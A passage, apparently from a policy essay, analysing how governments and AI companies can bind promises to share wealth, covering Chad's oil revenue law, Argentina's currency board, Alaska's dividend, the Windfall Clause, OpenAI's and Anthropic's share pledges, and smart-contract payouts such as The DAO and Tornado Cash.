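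The debt came to $65.7 million. Chad expected to earn about $1.4 billion from oil that year, according to Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008), so 17 days of oil income were enough to pay off the lender that enforced the agreement. In Hart's terms, the collateral behind the promise had become far smaller than the gain from breaking it. The Bank had most influence before 2003, when Chad still needed it to get the pipeline built. Each year of production gave the government more money and made the loan matter less. GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* quotes critics who said the Bank never had any means of enforcing the agreement. This is slightly overstated, because the freeze brought Chad back to negotiations.

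The arrangement had two other weaknesses unrelated to the size of the loan. First, the government made its promise to the Bank, and the poor Chadians who were supposed to benefit had no claim under it. When the Bank left, they could not sue anybody or take over the account. Second, in the model a threat of revolt makes rulers share wealth, but the threat to President Idriss Déby came from armed rebels, who reached the capital in 2006 and again in 2008. Déby wanted money for weapons and soldiers, so the list of priority sectors grew to include security.

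A better design might have made the oil companies owe the money directly to a trust for Chad's citizens, whatever happened to the loan. Déby could still have stopped the oil, as he threatened to in 2006, but he would have given up most of his own revenue. We can't know whether he would have done so. But the case does show that a lender can't enforce a promise through its loans once the ruler is rich enough not to need them.

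### Argentina's currency law

Argentina tried a different way of making a promise hard to break, arranging things so that breaking it would hurt almost everyone. Although the promise was not about sharing wealth, it is relevant because governments have seldom tried so hard to bind themselves with a rule.

After two bouts of hyperinflation, few people trusted an Argentine government that said it would stop printing money. The Convertibility Law of 1991 fixed the exchange rate against the dollar, and from 1992 one peso was worth one dollar. The central bank had to exchange pesos for dollars at that rate and hold reserves to back all the cash and bank reserves it issued. Changing the rate required an act of Congress, so a president could not do it by decree. The law also encouraged people to borrow and save in dollars, and many did. Each new dollar mortgage increased the harm a devaluation would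 do, because the borrower earned pesos and would owe far more of them.

The rule worked for almost eleven years. Inflation fell to nearly nothing, and the rate survived a banking panic in 1995 and a change of president in 1999. But because the government couldn't print money, it couldn't respond to a recession that began in 1998. Brazil, Argentina's main trading partner, devalued its currency in 1999, which made Argentine goods expensive. As the budget worsened, depositors began moving their savings abroad. In 2001 Congress passed a law that declared bank deposits untouchable. Within months the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Crowds filled the streets, police killed dozens of people and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned.

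In January 2002 Congress ended the one-to-one rate at the request of a new president, Eduardo Duhalde. The peso lost about 70% of its value within six months. The government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, well below the market rate, and dollar loans at one to one. Many depositors sued, and almost five years later, in 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that banks owed those still suing roughly what their dollars had been worth, in pesos.

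In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers break their promises when there is no unrest. Argentina's government broke this one during a revolt, partly because keeping it had helped cause the revolt. High exit costs probably made the rule last longer, since governments kept it through three years of recession, but they did not make it permanent, and they made its end much worse. Adding penalties to a wealth-sharing device involves the same trade-off. If the device cannot adjust in a slump, the penalties may fall mainly on the people it was meant to protect.

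### Alaska's dividend

Alaska was a democracy when it promised everyone a share of its wealth. In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from the state's northern coast, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. In 1982 the state began paying an equal yearly dividend to every resident who qualified, including children.

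A statute set the amount by formula. The state took 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years and divided half of that among recipients, which came to a little over half of the fund's income in an average year. Averaging over five years smoothed out good and bad markets, and the formula left politicians no amount to decide. The formula was the kind of promise that designers of commitment devices want, and governors and legislators of both parties paid what it required for 33 years, from 1983 to 2015.

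In 1999, Alaska's leaders asked voters whether the state could use some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government, and more than four in five refused. Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left the state with a deficit of billions of dollars. Alaska has no state sales tax, and it abolished its personal income tax in 1980. In June 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

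State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend statute required the payment regardless of the governor's wishes. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state's constitution bars the legislature from reserving revenue for a fixed purpose year after year, and the court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the state's later use of the earnings. Legislators must therefore vote for the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. This meant the statutory formula had never been binding, although nobody had recognized this for a generation.

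The legislature has set the dividend by bargaining ever since, although the formula remained law. In 2018 it passed a law limiting how much the state could take from the fund each year to about 5% of the fund's average value, but the law did not set residents' share of that money. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, the dividend reached $3,284, including a one-off payment for energy costs. In 2025 it was $1,000, about a quarter of what the formula would have paid. After inflation this was among the smallest dividends in the state's history, although the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

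Voters objected to the cuts, but the state did not go back to paying the formula amount. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend. As governor he proposed an amendment to write the dividend into the constitution, but the legislature did not send it to voters. In December 2025 he again asked for the full formula amount in the 2026 dividend, more than $3,000 a person, in a budget that would have drawn heavily on the state's savings. He cannot run again in November 2026, so the next governor will have to deal with the dispute.

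Alaska is a difficult case for both sides of the argument. In the model, poor voters keep transfers going, but Alaska's elected legislators cut the dividend year after year rather than adopt an income tax, which would have put more of the burden on the rich. A flat dividend is worth most, relative to income, to the poorest residents, and the cut cost a family with four dividends the same amount whether it earned $30,000 or $300,000. Poor Alaskans therefore got less from the vote than the model's B, and a device that could pay automatically would have served them better.

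But leaving the dividend to a vote also let the state adjust when oil revenue fell unexpectedly. The formula did not allow for such a fall, and a binding version would have forced the state to raise taxes or close schools, which some Alaskans would have preferred. Because elected politicians could choose, the dividend shrank without disappearing, and no governor has ever proposed to end it. More than forty years after it began, every qualifying resident still receives one.

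### How much a few cases can bear

In the example economy used earlier, if a period is a year, impatient citizens would accept a device with a failure rate of up to 8.6% a year, and patient ones up to 2.4%. The cases allow a rough comparison. If any one-sided cut in what the rulers had promised counts as a failure, the original terms lasted 7 years in Chad, 11 in Argentina, 26 in Russia and 33 in Alaska. That is four failures in 77 years, or about 5% a year, which impatient citizens would accept but patient ones would not.

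Adding Germany changes the answer. If its insurance has lasted since 1883 without a final break, there are four failures in 220 years, or 1.8% a year, and patient citizens would accept that as well. The result therefore depends on one case, and its classification is disputable because a stricter reader would count Brüning's cuts as a failure. The 1.8% estimate also counts Alaska's reduced dividend as a complete collapse. These cases cannot support a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

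The sample is also biased. Writers discuss Chad's promise because it failed and Bismarck's scheme because it lasted, and they mostly leave out promises that a government quietly dropped after two years or never wanted to break. To estimate how often governments keep such promises, researchers would have to list every wealth-sharing promise of a certain kind in a set of countries, including the forgotten ones, and follow each until it ended. Knutsen and Rasmussen's records of pension programmes come closest to such a list, but they used these records to study how long regimes last.

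A few cases can still refute a general claim. Germany's rulers kept a promise to workers without giving them control of the government, at least if a weak parliament does not count as control. In Chad, an outside enforcer and a foreign bank account were not enough to make the government keep its promise. Alaska's voters have not always protected a transfer that most of them want.

In the model, rulers break their promises in calm periods, but only Russia clearly fits that pattern. Argentina and Alaska broke theirs in budget crises, when keeping them had become expensive. Chad did so as oil money was rising and rebels were arming. A device that guards only against greedy rulers in good times would not have covered those three cases.

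| Promise | What was meant to hold it | How long the original terms lasted | Who changed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1883–89: insurance against sickness, accidents and old age | Statute, workers' contributions and their seats on the funds' boards | Still running, with cuts and increases | Governments of every kind, without abolishing it |
| Russia, 1864: a fixed share of assembly seats for peasants | Imperial statute | 26 years | The tsar's government, in 1890 |
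| Chad, 1999: about 80% of oil royalties and dividends for the poor | Law, an account in London, a supervisory board and World Bank loans | 7 years, about 2 of them with oil revenue | Chad's government and parliament, in 2005; the Bank left in 2008 |
| Argentina, 1991: one peso for one dollar | Statute, full reserves and the cost of breaking dollar contracts | Almost 11 years | Congress and a new president, in 2002 |
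| Alaska, 1982: a yearly dividend, soon set by formula | Statute and voters' support | 33 years | The governor, in 2016, and the legislature each year since |

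## Whether contracts and share pledges bind AI companies

Unlike Chad's government, a company is subject to a state that can make it pay its debts, so it can bind itself in a way that rulers cannot. This matters because AI companies may come to hold much of the wealth that citizens would want a share of. How firmly a promise binds a company depends on what the company owes, who can change the terms, who can sue, who decides how to spend the money, and what happens if someone else takes control.

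### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out a contract for AI developers to sign before they know whether they will become extremely rich. The other party would be a distributor, an organisation that receives the payments and spends them to benefit humanity. The developer would owe nothing in ordinary times, and its payments would become large only if its annual pre-tax profits passed 1% of world output, a level for which O'Keefe and colleagues found no precedent.

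The payments follow a schedule like income tax bands. The table applies the schedule to their example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | 0 |
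| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away about a tenth of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a firm that earns more always keeps more. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates as an illustration and picked $5 trillion to make the arithmetic easy.

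World output last year was about $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The 1% rate would therefore start at $118 billion of profit and the 20% rate at $1.18 trillion. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. It earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, and a signatory with the same profits would now owe about $150 million.

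O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute the money. They want the distributor to spend it effectively, be accountable for its decisions and be accepted by the public, and they want firms to be willing to sign. These aims can conflict, because having the public elect the people who spend the money would help with acceptance, but firms would be easier to recruit if they could influence the spending.

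Firms might sign such pledges for selfish reasons. A good reputation attracts staff and customers, and governments may be slower to tax or seize a company that has promised to share. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made enormous profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for between $22 million and $109 million, in 2015 dollars, to spend on social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

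Union Minière, like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, offered to share because it feared losing more. A contract signed in 1946 would have bound it to the offer after the fear had passed.

### Whether directors may sign it

Company directors must act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue a board that promised away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allows such a promise. Delaware courts defer to directors' business decisions, including gifts that bring only goodwill, but they expect a gift to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on a company's tax deduction for charity, 10% of its annual taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, the court approved a gift to a museum that one side valued at 15% to 17% of the company's net income.

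A signatory with profits well above 1% of world output would exceed these figures. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion every year from 2060 onwards, and they discount future payments by 10% a year. On these assumptions, the promise costs $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the grant was probably appropriate at the time.

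The expected cost rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. For a firm with a one-in-five chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the same method gives about $340 billion. Directors can defend the promise most easily when almost nobody expects the company to pay, so a firm that already expects enormous profits may have waited too long to make it. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that judges are more likely than usual to depart from precedent when ruling on such a novel contract.

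Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have more freedom to give because they are Delaware public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of these for-profit companies may pursue a stated public mission along with shareholders' financial interests.

### How a signatory could escape

The promise's low expected cost makes it legal to sign, but could also make it cheap to break. If one party to an American contract announces that it will not perform, the other can sue at once, and the court estimates what the broken promise was worth. For a payment that depends on a remote event, a judge might award about the $649 million above, or nothing because the loss is too speculative. The firm would then be free of an obligation that could have reached $488 billion a year. Firms that foresaw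 a windfall before a judge could would gain the most from breaking the promise early.

The contract could provide for a court order to perform instead of damages, but judges have discretion over such orders. It could fix a large sum for breach in advance, though courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, small payments begin when the firm's profits reach 0.1% of world output. These payments would be evidence that the firm meant to be bound, and would give the distributor practice before the sums became large.

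They also mention a version that would be harder for the firm to escape, in which it gives a nonprofit bonds that turn into shares if the firm earns a windfall. The nonprofit would own the bonds from the start, so it would not have to persuade a judge that a distant event was worth something. Issuing the shares at signing would make escape even harder.

Another weakness is that the distributor, as the other party to the contract, may be the only one able to sue. A distributor whose board the firm had chosen, or which hoped for the firm's goodwill, might settle for very little. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest legal duties for the people who run the distributor, outside review, and a right for individuals to challenge how it manages the money. None of these lets an ordinary beneficiary sue the firm itself, so the contract would have to grant that right.

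A firm might also hide its profits by booking them in a sister company that had not signed the contract, so O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the contract to all affiliates and require one set of accounts for the whole group. A firm that earns a great deal and spends it is a harder case. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $1.0 billion, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Most of its long-term commitments are for computing, which it has good commercial reasons to buy, and a court could not easily say which purchases were excessive.

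Measuring the windfall by the company's market value would avoid this, since managers can't push the share price down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Paying in shares solves that problem too, because it requires no cash.

### Whether competing firms would join

A company might refuse to sign a windfall clause because its rivals had not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this problem using a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, each firm chooses how much care to take. A careless firm is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

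Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be careless. In an invented example, two careful firms each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 95%. If one firm cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 80%. Without a sharing clause, that firm's expected value is 47.5 if it is careful and 56 if it is careless, so it cuts corners. If the winner must give the loser 30 of the 100, and the loser values that money as much as its own, being careful is still worth 47.5, but being careless is worth only 46.4.

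The paper finds that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of circumstances, and that they join more often when the race is more dangerous. Even firms that learn how strong their rivals are seldom want to withdraw. These findings are encouraging for recruitment, but they depend on how firms value the gift. In the illustration, the firm would cut corners again if the loser valued the 30 only half as much as 30 of its own money.

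A firm that stays in the agreement during the race may still refuse to pay after winning. The 2021 paper notes that firms must believe one another's commitments, and the benefits in its model depend on that belief. Whether a winner actually pays would depend on the courts.

### What AI companies have promised so far

O'Keefe and colleagues counted OpenAI among their precedents. In 2019 OpenAI had moved from being purely a nonprofit to running a company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive any returns above the investors' caps. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to further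 shares, that takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The exchange leaves OpenAI's nonprofit better off if the company does moderately well and worse off if AI profits become extreme, which is the case O'Keefe and colleagues were worried about. Let K be the total that the caps allowed everyone else to receive, and P the total that the company eventually pays out. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received P − K once P exceeded K. It now receives 0.26P, leaving the warrant aside and assuming that later share issues don't dilute its stake. The caps would have given it more if P exceeded K/0.74, or about 1.35K. The warrant makes up some of the difference, but how much depends on the number of shares, which OpenAI described only as significant in its announcement.

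On 18 October 2026, a month before its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. The Fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI had disrupted.

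According to Mint, the company issued 846,840,960 shares to the Fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which the shares are worth about $75 billion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, a company would owe that much in one year only if its profit that year reached about $1.5 trillion. A share pledge therefore starts to matter far sooner than a promise about windfall profits.

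Additions to the Fund would come slowly, however. If each 50% rise builds on the last and the board always adds the full 2%, the company must reach 7.6 times the baseline before the Fund holds 15%, and 58 times the baseline before the Fund holds 25%.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives their shareholdings after the listing, which were worth roughly $149 billion at the same closing price, so the pledges come to about $119 billion. This is much more than the Fund holds, but Mint describes the pledges as non-binding. Anthropic estimates that the Fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations together cover roughly 20% of its shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

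In the earlier example economy, the device that prevented a revolt cost the elite 12% of their income. Anthropic's combined pledges are at least roughly that large, so their size is not the main reason to doubt them. But the givers would choose which causes receive the money, whereas the device in the example pays every citizen equally.

Elon Musk responded to the Fund by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Musk has himself promised children shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. American courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient has relied on it, and a child who has received nothing will find it hard to show reliance. Once a trustee or an account in the child's name holds the shares, however, Musk could not take them back.

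The table puts the same five questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What is owed | Who can change it | Who can sue | Who decides the spending | If control changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposal) | Up to 50% of extreme profits | Firm and distributor together | The distributor | The distributor | Contract binds the successor if well drafted |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of the company in 2025, and a warrant | The Foundation | State attorneys general, for misuse of charitable assets | The Foundation's board | The Foundation keeps its shares or is paid for them |
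| Anthropic's Fund | 5% of shares; more if the board chooses | The company, as owner | Shareholders | The company, unless it delegates the choice | A buyer of the company acquires the Fund |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their wealth | Each founder | Nobody | Each founder | No effect on the pledge |
| Musk's SpaceX shares for children | The shares he promised | Musk, until he transfers them | Nobody, until then | Musk, until then | Depends on his successors' willingness |

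### Who can take a pledge back

OpenAI's arrangement is now the strongest of those in force on the second question, because a separate organisation already owns the shares. The company can reduce the Foundation's percentage by issuing new shares to others, as it can with any shareholder, but it cannot cancel the Foundation's holding.

Anthropic placed its shares in an LLC that it wholly owns. It says this makes it easier to move between different forms of giving than a charity would. It also makes the commitment easier to change, because the owner of an LLC can normally rewrite its rules unless it has given someone else a right to object. The company said in October that it would publish more about the Fund's governance in the coming months. The other shareholders lose nothing until the subsidiary sells the shares or gives them away, and the board decides when that happens.

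OpenAI's better position today follows a change that shows how even a strong form of commitment can be given up. The nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps on investors' returns, and it agreed to exchange that right for shares. Most of its board members also sat on the board of the company, which needed investors who disliked the caps. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, examined the exchange and let it proceed after winning conditions on safety and governance. Nobody broke a contract, and the nonprofit may have made a good bargain, but the promise ended after six years because the nonprofit, which could have insisted on it, gave it up.

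Google is a more reassuring precedent. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy in some form, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. The promise was easy to keep because it was small for a company of Google's size and left the form of giving open.

### Who can sue and who spends the money

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* observes that only a company's stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors. Delaware law specifically lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if directors fail to balance profit with the public mission. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price, about 22,500 shares would be enough. The law gives no such right to the people the mission is supposed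 to help, so a translator who lost her job to Anthropic's models could not sue the company for failing to use its Fund.

Shareholders have the power of enforcement, but they would gain from a breach, because each would own slightly more of the company if the Fund never gave anything away. Myerson's courtiers would likewise overlook a ruler's broken promise to the poor because they would gain from it. Some shareholders care about the mission, and Anthropic's employees hold shares, so a suit is possible. A suit would be more likely if a charity with its own lawyers had a legal claim to the money.

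State attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation on the public's behalf and can sue directors who misuse a charity's assets. They are elected officials with many other duties, and whether they act depends partly on politics. But they have no stake in the company's profits, so they are better placed than shareholders to protect a charitable gift.

Neither company gives the public a say in the spending. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, the Foundation announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, purposes its own directors had chosen. Anthropic's board has the final say unless it delegates the decision, and it has already ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Neither organisation has to respond to citizens who want the money spent on something else, such as housing.

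### What happens when control changes

Control of Anthropic is divided between two bodies, in an arrangement that separates wealth from power unusually clearly. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that holds a special class of stock and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, where the founders have a majority, elects the other three.

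Mint reports that each Anthropic founder can part with 98% of the shares held at the listing before losing a vote in the Class F share. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also holds irrevocable rights to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. A founder who kept the 80% pledge in full would therefore have as much say over Anthropic as before, which in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would be redistributing wealth without extending the vote.

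Whether anyone could make them keep the pledge depends partly on the Trust, whose power is indirect. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Trust chooses directors and gives advice but does not run the company. A board majority elected by the Trust could add shares to the Fund as the company grew, or give the Fund independent managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's control of the board protects the Fund only while they tolerate that control.

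The founders' share also has no fixed end date. According to Libnanews, under the final prospectus, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. The Trust would keep its right to choose most of the board. The first draft of the prospectus had no founders' share, and a later draft added it, according to The Legal 500. The same people who had written the mission into the company's charter therefore lawfully changed who would protect it, within a year of drafting.

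The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that if someone not committed to Anthropic's mission obtained the Trust's stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. A takeover of the whole company is a greater danger for the Fund. The buyer would also own the LLC, and merger agreements often cancel, without payment, shares held by the target's subsidiaries. A buyer of OpenAI, by contrast, would have to pay the Foundation for its shares or let it keep them.

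The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how a new owner can bypass a protective board without abolishing it. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Investors and several American states objected, and in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever removed the brand's chief executive after a dispute over political issues, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. The board had a contract, a reputation and a founder willing to speak in public, but Unilever owned the assets and could transfer them.

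### A public stake by law

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in AI companies. Under such a law, companies would have to hand over the shares whether or not they had promised anything. The public would receive money whenever a company paid dividends, whatever its level of profit, or whenever the public sold shares.

A stake brings income, but whether it brings control depends on the class of share. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, according to Zinner. Both hold Class N shares, which earn the same as ordinary shares but have no vote on general matters. If the public's half came as Class N shares, the public would receive half of any dividends but could not vote on general matters.

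Ordinary voting shares would give the public less voting power than its share of ownership. Suppose Anthropic issued the public as many new Class A shares as there are shares of every kind today. The public would then own half the company and about 58% of the Class A shares. Because Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, the public would have about 29% of that vote, while the founders would still have 50.1%. The public could not elect a single director by itself unless the law also overrode the company's charter.

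To give the public control, a bill would have to do so explicitly and specify who casts the votes. A minister would vote as the government wished. An elected board of trustees would come closer to actually transferring power to citizens, and rulers who wanted to keep their power would resist it most. Giving the public half the income but no votes would resemble the perfect commitment device in Acemoglu's model, except that Congress could repeal it.

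The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If courts treated the stake as a taking, taxpayers would have to pay for it. If they treated it as a tax, Congress could probably impose it, but later Congresses could reduce it as easily as Alaska's governor and legislators reduced the dividend.

### The state above the company

All of these arrangements ultimately depend on a court, an attorney general or a legislature. A company's promise is therefore easier to enforce than a ruler's only while the state is independent of the company, so there is still the question of who would make the state enforce it.

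Delaware earns a large part of its budget from fees and taxes on companies that choose its law, and those companies can switch to another state's. After a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. A higher court restored the package in 2025. That year, with more companies threatening to leave, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling owners. A distributor suing a signatory for hundreds of billions of dollars would be relying on laws that the signatory's lawyers could help to rewrite.

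The Windfall Clause would also have to be enforced when the power imbalance between company and government is greatest. A company would owe the 20% rate only after earning $1.18 trillion a year at today's prices, more than all but a handful of governments collect in taxes. If Drago and Laine are right that governments would by then depend on taxes from AI companies, the defendant's taxes might fund the court's salaries. Anthropic's ban on political spending covers only the shares in its Fund, so the company and its founders can still spend other money on lobbying.

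Where the state is not independent of its rulers, company pledges follow the rulers' wishes. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that Chinese company law requires firms to accept government supervision and bear social responsibilities, but courts cannot enforce this provision. In 2021, Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to President Xi Jinping's campaign for "common prosperity", after regulators had fined it heavily and blocked the listing of its financial affiliate. The state could obtain money from the company, but Chinese citizens had no comparable power to make the state spend it on them or keep collecting it.

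A share pledge can't help the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because they would have to ask the elite's own courts to enforce it. In a working democracy, voters can tax an AI company whether or not it has pledged anything. Pledges add most where courts are independent but the legislature is unwilling to tax, or may become unwilling later. A legislature can repeal a tax by a simple vote, but in most democracies it would have to pay compensation to take shares that an independent trust already owned.

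Contracts and share pledges may also help people abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American company's AI has no vote in the United States. A contract between that company and a global distributor could give her a share of the proceeds. If the company refused to pay, though, the distributor would have to be willing to sue, and an American court would have to be willing to order payment to foreigners while American voters wanted the same money.

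## Whether code or AI systems could enforce a promise against its maker

A program that already held the money could pay the call-centre worker in Manila without waiting for an American judge to order it. Programs that hold and pay out assets have existed for about ten years, and thieves have stolen from many of them. AI systems that could collect a tax or enforce a treaty exist only as proposals.

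### How a smart contract would pay a dividend

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, so that no bank can edit it alone. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that moves assets when certain conditions hold. The US appeals court judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains how they work on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. Each contract has a public address, acts only when a user prompts it, and costs the user a small fee each time. Rulers could use one to pay citizens a dividend as follows:

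1. While the threat of revolt lasts, the two sides agree on the amount, the dates and the recipients, and programmers turn the agreement into code.
2. The programmers upload the code to the ledger, where anyone can read it.
3. The programmers give up their power to alter the code. Nobody can undo this step.
4. The rulers send digital tokens to the contract's address. From then on, the tokens move only as the code allows.
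5. On each payment date somebody prompts the contract. It checks the date and whether it has already paid for that period, then sends every recipient an equal amount.

Rulers could not stop these payments by dismissing a minister or bribing a judge. But the contract controls only what is already on the ledger, so it cannot collect taxes, which come out of wages and profits earned elsewhere. A token can stand for a share in a factory, but if the factory's manager ignores the token's owner, only a court or the police can make the manager comply. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the same point about escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money. Escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet, and most common-law courts will not enforce a transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

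The rulers would therefore have to pay in advance. In the example economy, the dividend that prevents a revolt gives citizens 5% of output in every period. If a period is a year and the fund earns 4% above inflation, paying that dividend forever requires a deposit of 125% of a year's output, or two and a half years of the elite's entire income. Norway's national fund is larger relative to output, but it took about thirty years of oil revenue to build. The assets on existing ledgers are also small. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* put the whole cryptocurrency market at $2.48 trillion in March 2026, about 2% of a year's world output.

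A dividend would need tokens with a steady value. The usual kind are worth a dollar each because a company holds dollars to back them, and some of these companies can freeze their tokens. When the US Treasury sanctioned a group of smart contracts in August 2022, the company Circle froze its dollar tokens at the listed addresses.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a citizen. Children will be born and recipients will die after the code can no longer be changed, so the contract must get its list of recipients from a register outside the ledger. Whoever keeps the register can invent recipients and collect their shares.

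### When a community overrides its code

In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million worth of Ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a smart contract that served as an investment fund. Members would vote on projects, and the fund's terms gave the code precedence over any plain-language description. That June an attacker noticed that the contract sent out a withdrawal before deducting it from the member's balance. By repeating the request before the deduction, the attacker took about 3.6 million Ether, then worth some $50 million.

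The transfers followed the code, so under the fund's own terms the attacker had arguably broken no rule. But a waiting period in the contract kept the money from leaving for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the Ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it. On 20 July the operators of most of the computers that ran the network adopted the change. A minority refused and continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

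The people who run a ledger can change it if they want to. That weakens the claim that code can bind anyone for ever, but it weakens the case for a dividend contract less, because the people who reversed the theft lived in many countries and no single ruler could have ordered them to do it. They have also been reluctant to do it again. In 2018, in an informal vote, Ether holders rejected a proposal to release about 514,000 Ether locked up by a coding accident.

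Citizens whose dividend was recorded on a large public ledger would depend on the goodwill of the strangers who ran it, as Chadians depended on the World Bank. Those strangers would have less reason than the Bank did to bargain with a president. If the government ran the ledger, it could rewrite the record whenever it liked.

### What governments can do about code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pool users' deposits so that outsiders cannot tell who withdrew what. Its developers could at first update the pools, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that left at least twenty contracts nobody could ever change. In August 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued, and in November 2024 an appeals court ruled for them.

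The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these pools. The pools kept running despite the sanctions, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

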